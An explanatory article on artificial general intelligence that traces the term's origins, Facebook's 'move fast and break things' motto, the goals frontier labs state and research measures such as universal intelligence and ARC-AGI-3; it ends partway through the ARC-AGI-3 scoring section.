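# Artificial general intelligence as the goal of frontier labs: definitions, missions and the criticism of moving fast

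## Where do the term AGI and the motto "move fast and break things" come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means artificial intelligence with broad ability at or above the human level. More careful definitions differ and are sometimes incompatible, so it matters which definition someone is using. Several frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, say they are trying to build AGI.

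"Move fast and break things" was a motto of the social network Facebook in its early years. It now stands for the habit of releasing a product first and fixing the harm afterwards. Critics of the frontier labs use it to describe how those companies work, or how they should not work.

### A name for an old ambition

The ambition to build AGI is much older than the term. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) quotes a 1958 keynote speech in which Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, announced that machines could already think, learn and create. Simon expected them "in a visible future" to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. Most of the programs researchers went on to build were narrow, each designed for a single task.

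The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 conference paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. The paper is mainly about "assemblers", hypothetical machines that would build things molecule by molecule and copy themselves. Gubrud feared that they would set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control, and late in the paper discusses AI as a second technology that could do the same. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that match or beat the human brain "in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where the work would otherwise need a human mind, such as managing a mine or planning a battle. Unlike soldiers and factory workers, a fully automated war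 machine would not get tired or "resist being herded into senseless wars".

The military setting has since disappeared from accounts of the term. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes Gubrud's definition without the words "industrial or military", so it reads "any phase of operations".

Nobody took up Gubrud's use of the term at the time. It caught on through a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing, a collection on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought this too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He explained this in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He emailed friends for suggestions, and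 Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001 and say that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers it as "2002 or so". He dates the book to 2005, while the DeepMind paper cites it as 2007.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same thing, but Goertzel had two objections to that term. It implied that all other AI was weak, which seemed unfair to the builders of Deep Blue, a powerful chess computer, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. He also liked that "AGI" recalled the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. Still, he was never entirely happy with "AGI", and conceded that no real intelligence is totally general.

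The book's definition, which Burnell and colleagues reproduce, is very different from Gubrud's. It requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created. It does not mention jobs or compare the system with people. A system that learned readily across many fields, but never became as good as a competent adult in any of them, might well meet the book's definition but would fail Gubrud's test. The disagreement over what AGI means has therefore existed from the start.

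For some years, only a small group on the edge of the field used the term AGI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), describes researchers who kept working through the "AI winter" of the 1990s, a period of low funding and low expectations. Goertzel told Musser that anyone who talked then of building real thinking machines got the reputation of "a nutcase". The group began holding an annual conference in 2008. Companies then took up AGI. Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google later bought it. OpenAI followed in 2015. Its stated mission is to ensure that AGI, which it defines by performance at economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity" (*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025). *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes AGI as a "north-star goal" for AI research but notes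 that researchers still contest what the term means.

### Generality, performance and what AGI is not

Most definitions of AGI combine two properties that can vary separately. Generality is how many kinds of task a system can do, and performance is how well it does each of them. Musser illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator and an early large language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text. The calculator is superhuman at multiplying long numbers but can do nothing outside arithmetic. The language model was far more general, since it would attempt almost any task that could be put into words, such as a summary, a translation, a sum or a love poem, but it did much of this badly. Averaging each machine's scores over a thousand assorted tasks might give two similarly low numbers, which would hide the difference between a narrow system and a weak one.

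Current systems are harder to assign to a single level because their performance varies so much between tasks, a pattern researchers call a jagged profile. The same system can be better than nearly everyone at one kind of problem and worse than a child at another.

Much of the argument about AGI is over how high to set the threshold on each dimension. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, bases his almost entirely on generality. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser, meaning that a model which handles language can take on an open-ended set of requests. Someone who also requires human-level performance in all areas will reject that conclusion, though the two may agree on all the facts about the models.

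Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, whereas AGI is around the human level. The idea of superintelligence, too, is older than the term AGI. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The early AGI researchers expected to reach both, since they saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level, which Goertzel described to Musser as "an arbitrary point".

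Gubrud had already given a more mechanical reason to expect the gap between AGI and superintelligence to be small. A computer that could reason as well as a person would also work without breaks and have direct access to databases and fast calculation, and its owners could copy it without putting each copy through twenty years of education. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability," he wrote in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, and he thought it likely that AI would bypass human equivalence altogether. This is a prediction about how development will go, and one can accept it and still distinguish the two concepts. The distinction is useful because a listener who takes "AGI" to mean superintelligence will find the claim that AGI has arrived absurd, when the speaker may only have meant that a program can now do a wide range of office work.

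AGI does not imply consciousness either. Gubrud wrote that his systems need not be "conscious", or have any other competence that their work did not call for. Goertzel also wanted to keep the two questions separate, which was his second reason for objecting to "strong AI". The philosopher John Searle had used that phrase for the thesis, which he attacked, that a machine running the right program would really have a mind. Burnell and colleagues likewise measure what a system can accomplish and leave aside how it does so. The "self-understanding" in the 2007 definition sounds closer to consciousness, though a system could presumably keep an accurate record of its own abilities and limits without experiencing anything. But Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people who now use the term mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine has a soul.

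### Facebook's motto

Nobody seems to have recorded the day Facebook adopted "move fast and break things". *Move fast and break things* (Popik) collects dated uses of the motto, the earliest of which is a tweet from June 2009 that already put it in the past tense. On 1 October 2009, Business Insider published an interview in which Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, said, "Unless you are breaking stuff, you are not moving fast enough." By the time Fortune (2012) visited, the phrase was on posters all over the company's campus, along with "Done is better than perfect".

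Zuckerberg explained the motto "move fast and break things" to investors in February 2012, when Facebook filed to sell shares to the public. In *Facebook IPO*, Zuckerberg (2012) argued that most companies slow down too much as they grow because they come to fear mistakes more than missed opportunities. He presented the motto as a response to this tendency, explaining that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough". By this reasoning, a company with no failures is probably trying too hard to avoid them. He also argued that a team learns more from many small releases than from trying to get everything right at once.

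In daily engineering, this meant shipping a change, watching what it did and fixing what went wrong. *Development and Deployment at Facebook* (Feitelson, Frachtenberg and Beck, 2013) describes a much more careful routine than the posters suggest. About 1,000 engineers wrote code, and there was no separate team of testers. A second engineer reviewed every line, and tens of thousands of automatic tests ran before the main weekly release. That release went first to internal servers, then to a few thousand machines serving about 1 percent of users, and to everyone only if no alarms went off. Every engineer with code in the release had to be online while it went out. If something failed, the team could withdraw the change responsible or use a control system called Gatekeeper to switch off only the new feature. Smaller releases went out twice a day on other workdays. Facebook's *Rapid release at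 massive scale* describes a schedule of three releases a day, containing 500 to 700 changes in total.

All this works because the software runs on the company's own servers, so a repair reaches everybody quickly, and because each change is small enough to trace and undo. It also depends on somebody noticing the fault, which Feitelson and colleagues admit is not always easy. They write that a small error in the ranking of news stories could wrongly favour some stories and be easy to miss. They also report that Facebook held privacy-related code to a higher standard than the rest, so even then the company did not apply the motto evenly.

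In Stanford eCorner's *Lessons Learned from Breaking Things* (2013), Jocelyn Goldfein, a director of engineering, tells a story that shows what employees took the motto to mean. In her fifth week, she accidentally ran a test script on live data. It sent messages about 14,000 software bugs to everyone who had ever followed them, and email went down across the company. She expected to be "tarred and feathered". Instead, the email team added capacity and cleared the backlog, and colleagues asked whether she might send a digest next time. Nobody told her that she should not have tried. The site stayed up, and the people affected were employees who had signed up for that way of working.

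Outside developers who built apps on Facebook's platform complained that its updates broke their apps, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook's "Move Fast, Break Things" Era Is Over* (2014). On 30 April 2014, at F8, the company's conference for those developers, Zuckerberg replaced "move fast and break things" with "Move fast with stable infra", short for infrastructure. The audience laughed, the Associated Press (2014) reported. Zuckerberg explained that stopping to fix bugs "was slowing us down more than we were actually improving our speed", according to the transcript published by The Singju Post. He promised to support the platform's core functions for at least two years after any change and to fix major bugs within 48 hours.

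So Facebook dropped "break things" from its motto because breaking things slowed it down. Within two months, Hoffmann (2014), in *Reckoning with a Decade of Breaking Things*, described the change as a renewed commitment to efficiency. That is a fair reading of the reason Zuckerberg gave, but not quite of the whole speech, in which he also conceded that Facebook's hacker culture was "focused on us" and not on the people it served. Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook executive, later defended the old slogan in *Move Fast, Break Things Explained* as a widely misunderstood warning against getting comfortable. His example is the decision to open Facebook, then a network for college students, to everybody, which risked losing its existing users. His defence is reasonable, but in that example Facebook was risking its own business.

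The motto became a byword for recklessness because of harms to people outside Facebook. Snopes' *Did Mark Zuckerberg Say, ‘Move Fast And Break Things’?* quotes the makers of a television documentary, who summarized these harms as the company's failure to protect millions of users' data and the spread of false news and disinformation. The best-known data case came to light in 2018. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained information on as many as 87 million people, by Facebook's estimate, through a quiz app that only a small fraction of them had used. The same year, United Nations investigators reported that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar.

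It is uncertain how much of this the motto explains. The quiz app relied on a permission that let an app ask a user for data that friends had shared with that user. The permission worked as Facebook had designed it, and Zuckerberg announced its end in the same keynote that retired the slogan. But releasing a product, watching it and repairing it could do little once the data had been taken, because Facebook could close the permission but could not recover the copies. In the webcomic xkcd, which Popik also quotes, a character with this motto lists the jobs he has lost because of it, including surgeon, pharmacist and air traffic controller.

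When people in AI invoke the motto now, as Hassabis has in warning against it, they usually have these later harms in mind rather than the weekly release with its 1 percent trial. Their worry raises the questions of what the frontier labs are building and how fast they should build it. The second question is hard to answer without the first, because how much breakage people can tolerate depends on what might break and whether someone can repair it.

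## What do the frontier labs say they are building?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are all trying to build AI that could do most of what people do with their minds, but they describe the goal differently. OpenAI's best-known definition of AGI concerns economically valuable work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, compares AI with the full range of human thought. Anthropic mostly avoids the term AGI, and its legal purpose doesn't specify a level of ability to reach. A system could therefore meet one lab's standard but fall well short of another's.

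### OpenAI and economically valuable work

OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles that is still on the company's website, defines the AGI in OpenAI's mission as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI intends to build such systems itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build them. The definition also matters to OpenAI's promise in the Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, because someone would have to decide what counts as close.

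The definition combines autonomy, superiority to humans, and breadth measured by economic value. All of these are vaguer than they look.

"Highly autonomous" presumably excludes a chatbot that only answers questions, however well it answers them. How long a system must be able to work alone is less clear. One program might finish a day's coding without help and then need an engineer to check it. Another might handle a warehouse's orders for a month but alert the manager whenever a supplier raises a price. Human employees also ask questions and have their work checked, so needing some supervision can hardly disqualify a machine. A system may also be able to do more alone than people let it. If the law requires a doctor to sign every prescription, an AI that prescribes better than doctors will still not be working autonomously. Because "systems" is plural, a hundred specialized programs, each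 better than people at its own trade, would arguably fit the wording, although few people would call any one of them general.

Whether a system outperforms humans depends on which humans it is compared with. Most adults cannot draft a commercial lease, a typical property lawyer can, and a few specialists do it superbly. A system might easily beat the first group and never match the last. The answer also depends on what "outperform" means. Many customers will choose a translation that is slightly worse than a professional's if it arrives in seconds at a thousandth of the price. The journalist Billy Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, summarized the economic view of AGI as AI that does valuable labour "better or cheaper than a human". The Charter does not say "or cheaper", and adding it would lower the bar considerably. The tools people use matter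 too. If the fair comparison is with an accountant who has the best software available, then an AI has to beat people who are themselves using AI.

Economic value raises the most difficulties. Building, nursing, cooking and cleaning all have economic value, and the Charter does not exclude them. Read literally, its definition therefore requires AGI to have robots, or at least the ability to run them, yet people discussing AGI often assume that only work done at a computer counts. Caring for one's own children is also valuable but unpaid, so any measure based on wages will leave it out.

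The work that makes up the economy also changes. When most people worked on farms, a definition of AGI based on work would have been largely about ploughing and harvesting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the broadcaster CNBC in August 2025 that AGI is "not a super useful term", partly because companies and people define it differently (Newsio, 2025). One definition he mentioned is AI that does "a significant amount of the work in the world". According to Telecomlive's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman gets a rethink on the AI term*, he said the problem with this definition is that the work people do keeps changing.

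Automation itself causes some of that change. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that when AI is better at 90 percent of a job, people concentrate on the other 10 percent, which grows until it employs almost everyone. If he is right, an AI could take over most of the work of 2018 and still do less than half of what people later get paid for. Amodei thinks AI will eventually become so capable and cheap that this pattern no longer holds.

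### One system, several verdicts

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on how "most" is measured. In a hypothetical economy with 1,000 job tasks and a total wage bill of $100 billion, an AI system could outperform people at 600 tasks, mostly lower-paid ones, that account for only $30 billion in wages. That system would be AGI if "most" means more than half of all tasks, but not if it means more than half of total wages.

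Suppose that $45 billion of the wage bill goes to physical work, none of which the system can do. Excluding that work leaves $55 billion. The system's $30 billion is about 55 percent of that, so it now passes.

A few years later in this example, employers have given the system its 600 tasks, and competition has cut the price of that work from $30 billion to $15 billion. People still do the other $25 billion of desk work. The system's share is now 15 out of 40, or 37.5 percent, so it fails again although it has not got any worse. A test that counts whole jobs could be even harder to pass. If every job includes at least one task the system cannot do, it cannot fully replace any worker, even though it does 60 percent of the tasks.

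The Charter contains no rule for choosing among these readings. That was a small defect in 2018, when no AI system qualified as AGI under any of them. It is more serious once systems qualify under some readings but not others, because the company and its critics can then each choose the reading that gives the answer they prefer.

### OpenAI's other definitions

OpenAI has also defined AGI in at least two other ways. The mission statement on its *About* page defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention autonomy or work. Elsewhere on its site, OpenAI describes AGI as "a system that can solve human-level problems". This sounds like a much lower bar, since a system could solve many such problems without being better than people at any of them. A question-answering machine that never acted on its own might be AGI under either of these definitions, but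 it would not meet the Charter's definition.

More recent statements often leave the term undefined. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board of the nonprofit that governs OpenAI, repeated the mission without defining it in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Altman did the same a month later in *Our principles* (2026), where he described the goal as putting "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible.

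OpenAI did try to replace the single threshold with a scale. In July 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported, it showed its staff five levels of progress:

1. Chatbots that can hold a conversation.
2. Human-level problem solving.
3. Agents, meaning systems that can take actions.
4. AI that can aid in invention.
5. AI that can do the work of an entire organization.

Altman told Bloomberg in January 2025 that AGI had become "a very sloppy term" and that each of the five levels would count as AGI to some people. He hoped the levels would describe progress more specifically than a yes or no, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. His remark applies to OpenAI's own definitions too, since a system that "can solve human-level problems" sounds like Level 2, while "highly autonomous" work presumably starts at Level 3 and may need much more.

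### Google DeepMind and the whole human mind

In 2010, Hassabis pitched DeepMind to investors as a two-step plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. "People were quite confused," he recalled in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published. The founders used "solve intelligence" to mean building AGI and, ideally, also understanding the nature of intelligence. Hassabis used "everything else" to mean mainly the big questions in science and medicine. He suggested that the company might go back to using the two steps as its mission statement.

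Hassabis defines AGI as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". He explains this definition in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. The human brain is the only proof so far that general intelligence is possible, so Hassabis argues that nobody will know for sure that they have built a fully general system until it matches everything the brain can do.

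Hassabis uses "the human mind" to mean everything human brains have achieved, including the best work of artists, philosophers and scientists, rather than any one person's mind. He admits that no finite system can be the best at every task at once, because time, memory and information are limited. He considers the brain general because it has the potential to learn almost anything, especially with tools.

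As a test, Hassabis proposes training an AI system only on knowledge from before 1910 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. He told Perrigo that the question is whether a system can produce a worthy conjecture of its own, so proving even a very famous conjecture posed by somebody else would not be enough. In the conversation with Manyika, he asks for several feats of this kind, such as new physics or a game as elegant as Go. He also wants an exhaustive search for weaknesses, because a system that makes a great discovery and then gets elementary arithmetic wrong lacks the consistency he expects of a general mind.

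Almost no human could pass the relativity test. That is reasonable if the standard is everything humanity can do, but it makes Hassabis's AGI much harder to reach than AI at the level of an ordinary competent person. The test would also be difficult to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1910 than today's models learn from, so a model might fail only because it had too little training data. If it passed, some later physics might have slipped into that data. For now, the test is more useful as an illustration of what Hassabis means by creativity than as an actual exam.

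Meeting the Charter's standard doesn't guarantee meeting Hassabis's, or vice versa. An AI that did most office work better than people but never had an original scientific idea could satisfy a generous reading of the Charter and still fail Hassabis's test. A system with every human cognitive ability might pass his test but fall short of the Charter's if it were too slow or expensive to compete with human workers. Perrigo suggested to Hassabis that he was defining AGI as a scientist while "technologists" defined it by labour, and Hassabis called that "a great way of phrasing it". He also complained of "a lot of watering down" of the definition and mentioned raising money as one motive. He may well be right, although a standard built around scientific discovery also suits his own lab, whose most admired work is scientific.

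### Anthropic and "powerful AI"

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October before it sold shares to the public, gives this purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The wording has hardly changed since the company began. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the 2021 version, which had "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" instead of "the long-term benefit of humanity".

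The term "advanced AI" sets no endpoint for Anthropic's purpose. Any leading model of the day is advanced, so the company can pursue this purpose indefinitely without having to declare it achieved. *Making AI systems you can rely on*, Anthropic's page about the company, states the aim of building frontier systems that are "reliable, interpretable, and steerable". These words describe how a system should behave without specifying how capable it should be.

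Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes success as five conditions: researchers have solved the technical problems of AI safety, safe practice is universal and backed by law, AI strengthens democracy and global stability, it expands prosperity and human flourishing, and everyone shares its benefits. Building the most capable AI in the world would not be enough to meet them. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, acknowledges that Anthropic directly controls only some of these outcomes.

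For a description of the technology itself, one has to turn to her brother Dario. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei explains that he dislikes the term AGI because it is imprecise and has picked up "a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". He prefers "powerful AI" and lists six properties, which he repeated in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing.
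2. It can use everything that a person working remotely can use, such as text, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, with more skill than the most capable humans.
3. It can go off and work on a task for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a smart employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
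5. The computers used to train it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do.

Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His list specifies several things that the Charter leaves open. It compares AI with the very best humans, treats autonomy as roughly what a manager expects of a good employee, and counts physical work only as far as a computer can direct it. "Most relevant fields" is still vague, but much less so than "most economically valuable work".

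The fifth property is unusual because it depends on how much computing hardware exists as well as on how clever the model is. A model with all the other abilities would not qualify if it were so expensive that its owner could run only a dozen copies. Amodei includes this property because he is interested in AI's effect on the world, and a dozen copies would have much less effect than millions.

Amodei's definition of powerful AI describes a system that outperforms the most capable people at everything one can do through a computer. That is close to what most researchers would call superintelligence, especially given the system's speed and the number of copies. So when he wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could be one to two years away, he was predicting considerably more than a machine that does an ordinary office job.

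Anthropic's filing for investors suggests a more immediate target. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI. He reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. This is one reader's interpretation of a long legal document, but it is consistent with Amodei's earlier writing. Amodei had written that AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models and might build its own successors autonomously in one to two years.

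### Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and DeepSeek

The other labs mostly state their goals more briefly and less exactly. The statements below date from 2023 to 2025, and the companies may have revised them since.

Mark Zuckerberg had committed Meta, Facebook's parent company, to "building full general intelligence" (Fortune, 2025). In a public letter of July 2025, he changed the goal to "personal superintelligence" for everyone, an assistant that would help people pursue their own aims. He contrasted this with the goal of others in the industry who, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work from the centre. This is in effect a criticism of economic definitions like OpenAI's.

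In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed declarations of AGI as a way of gaming benchmarks and proposed economic growth of 10 percent as the real test. This test avoids the question of which tasks to count, but growth depends on much besides the ability of AI, including how quickly businesses adopt it. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now leads AI at Microsoft, announced that his team would pursue "humanist superintelligence". He meant very capable systems that stay within limits and often concentrate on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. Suleyman wants to avoid the high degree of autonomy that OpenAI includes in its definition of AGI.

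Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and said its aim was to understand the true nature of the universe. This resembles Hassabis's second step, using intelligence to solve everything else, but it doesn't define the first. The rocket company SpaceX now owns xAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and two partners started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and the company announced that safe superintelligence was its only goal and only product. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, told the news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's destination was AGI.

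### From AGI to superintelligence

Meta, Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence all chose the newer word, "superintelligence", and OpenAI has been moving towards it. In *Ten years*, written for OpenAI's anniversary in December 2025, Altman called it "almost certain" that the company would build superintelligence within another decade, and he ended by repeating its old mission about AGI. On 30 November 2026, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. Brockman had by then declared that AGI was here.

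OpenAI's leaders have become less attached to the term AGI, but the company is still ambitious, since its chief executive expects to build superintelligence within ten years. Some reporters have taken this change as a retreat. Euronews (2026) read Altman's principles of April 2026 as a sign that OpenAI was less concerned with AGI than in 2018 and more interested in spreading its technology widely. In August 2025, Fortune had described a turn from utopian visions to pragmatism. Euronews also spelled out AGI as "artificial general superintelligence", an example of how AGI and superintelligence have become confused.

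A better explanation is that AI systems now meet the looser definitions of AGI. The policy researcher Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that the term was useful when every system was far from every definition, because it indicated a rough direction. The best systems have now passed some people's definitions and remain well short of others', so people imagine very different things when they hear the term. A lab that wants to name a goal it hasn't reached therefore needs another word. The labs probably have a commercial reason too, since investors and recruits are unlikely to get excited about a goal that the company's own president says it has already reached.

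Using the term "superintelligence" only postpones the problem of definition, because somebody will still have to decide which humans a system must surpass, at what, and by how much. For now, people can use the word as they used "AGI" in 2018, to refer to something that clearly doesn't exist yet.

| Lab | Named goal | Yardstick | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI that benefits all of humanity; increasingly, superintelligence | Economically valuable work | Highly autonomous systems beat humans at most of it, and everyone benefits |
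| Google DeepMind | AGI ("solve intelligence") | All human cognitive abilities | Consistent ability across the whole range, plus original discoveries like general relativity |
| Anthropic | "Advanced AI", developed responsibly; for Amodei, "powerful AI" | Five public-benefit conditions; Amodei's six properties | AI is safe and its benefits are shared; for Amodei, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" |
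| Meta (2025) | Personal superintelligence | Help with each person's own aims | Everyone has it |
| Microsoft (2025) | Humanist superintelligence | Service to people, within limits; for Nadella, economic growth | Expert-level help with hard problems; for Nadella, 10 percent growth |
| xAI (2023) | Understanding the universe | Scientific understanding | Not specified |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Safe superintelligence | Safety and capability together | The company's single product exists and is safe |
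| DeepSeek (2024) | AGI | Not specified | Not specified |

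## How do researchers define and measure AGI?

Under most of the labs' definitions, somebody still has to decide what counts as AGI. Researchers have tried to narrow that choice by tying the term to something they can measure. Some define intelligence by learning and judge a system by how well it handles new situations. Others compare a system's abilities with those of people. These measures can give different results for the same system without any of them being wrong. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that three well-known proposals measure three different quantities, rather than giving three estimates of the same one.

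### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter surveyed about 70 informal definitions of intelligence from psychology and AI research. They then defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) expresses this definition as a formula.

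In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The reward takes the place of instructions because an agent may not understand language, much as a dog learns a trick better from treats than from an explanation. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins each round, and the agent wins a dollar if it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head wins half the time. A cleverer agent would keep count and change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

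An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every possible environment, added up with more weight on simple environments:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ^π

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment, such as the coin game. The sum, Σ, runs over every environment that a computer program could describe, provided its rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V_μ^π is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
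- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they consider a preference for simple explanations part of intelligence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. Both answers fit the data, but people reject 58 because its formula is needlessly complicated.

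Suppose three environments have complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, which give them weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that gets the full reward of 1 in the most complex environment and nothing in the others scores about 0.001. An all-rounder that gets 0.5 in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the third scores about 0.078, or 80 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards so far. The crude program can learn a little almost anywhere, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

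Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because finding K(μ) requires showing that no shorter program describes the environment. Some shorter programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, is not computable either.

Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which also can't be fully checked. If mathematicians instead defined randomness as passing a particular list of tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. Legg and Hutter think it is better to define the concept cleanly and accept that tests will only approximate it. This is a good argument, and the history of AI benchmarks since then has made it more convincing.

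A more serious difficulty is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter answer that changing the language, or "reference machine", adds at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for any reasonable choice. But the weight halves with every bit, so a difference of 10 bits changes it by a factor of about 1,000. In a language where a single short symbol meant "the game of chess", Deep Blue would score as highly intelligent. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, points out that the right choice of machine can make any software agent optimal. The definition therefore needs an independent way to decide which machines are reasonable.

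Universal intelligence also has no threshold for AGI. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a person would score, since human brains specialize in the kind of information that human senses provide. They wondered whether some learning programs might score about as well. Later work tried to make the measure usable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) concedes that the original is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that the formula still works with a smaller set of environments and proposes using games.

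### Skill-acquisition efficiency and ARC-AGI-3

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), AI researcher François Chollet also defines intelligence by learning, specifically as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. High performance at a familiar task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can raise performance with enough training data. Two players may end up equally good at a new card game, but one who masters it in ten hands is much better at learning than one who needs ten million. Bennett traces this idea to Legg and Hutter, since Chollet's measure also relies on Kolmogorov complexity.

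Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of this ability. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation counts a system as AGI if it can learn everything people can learn and needs no more experience than they do.

The foundation's earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consisted of puzzles with coloured grids. The test-taker saw a few grids before and after some change, worked out the rule and applied it to a new grid. Every puzzle had its own rule, so memorizing answers did not help. But a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and learn from the solutions, until few of the hidden puzzles were new to it. The foundation believes this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Google's Gemini 3, for example, correctly matched numbers to the colours used in ARC puzzles, although its prompt did not mention ARC or say which number stood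 for which colour.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player must explore to work them out and then plan how to win. The game waits for each move, so fast reactions are no advantage.

The designers tried to make the games depend only on knowledge that all people share, such as that objects persist, things fall and some things pursue goals. They used no words, numbers or conventions like green for "go". They also wanted each game to be unlike the rest, so they looked for a single program that could solve two games and was at least 50 percent shorter than the two separate solutions combined. If one existed, the games were probably too similar. The 25 public games only demonstrate the format.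 The other 110 are hidden, harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

The foundation paid 486 members of the public in San Francisco to try the games. Ten people attempted each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game solved it. A typical person might not solve them all.

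The score compares the number of actions that an AI system takes with a human baseline, roughly the middle result among the people who completed that level:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

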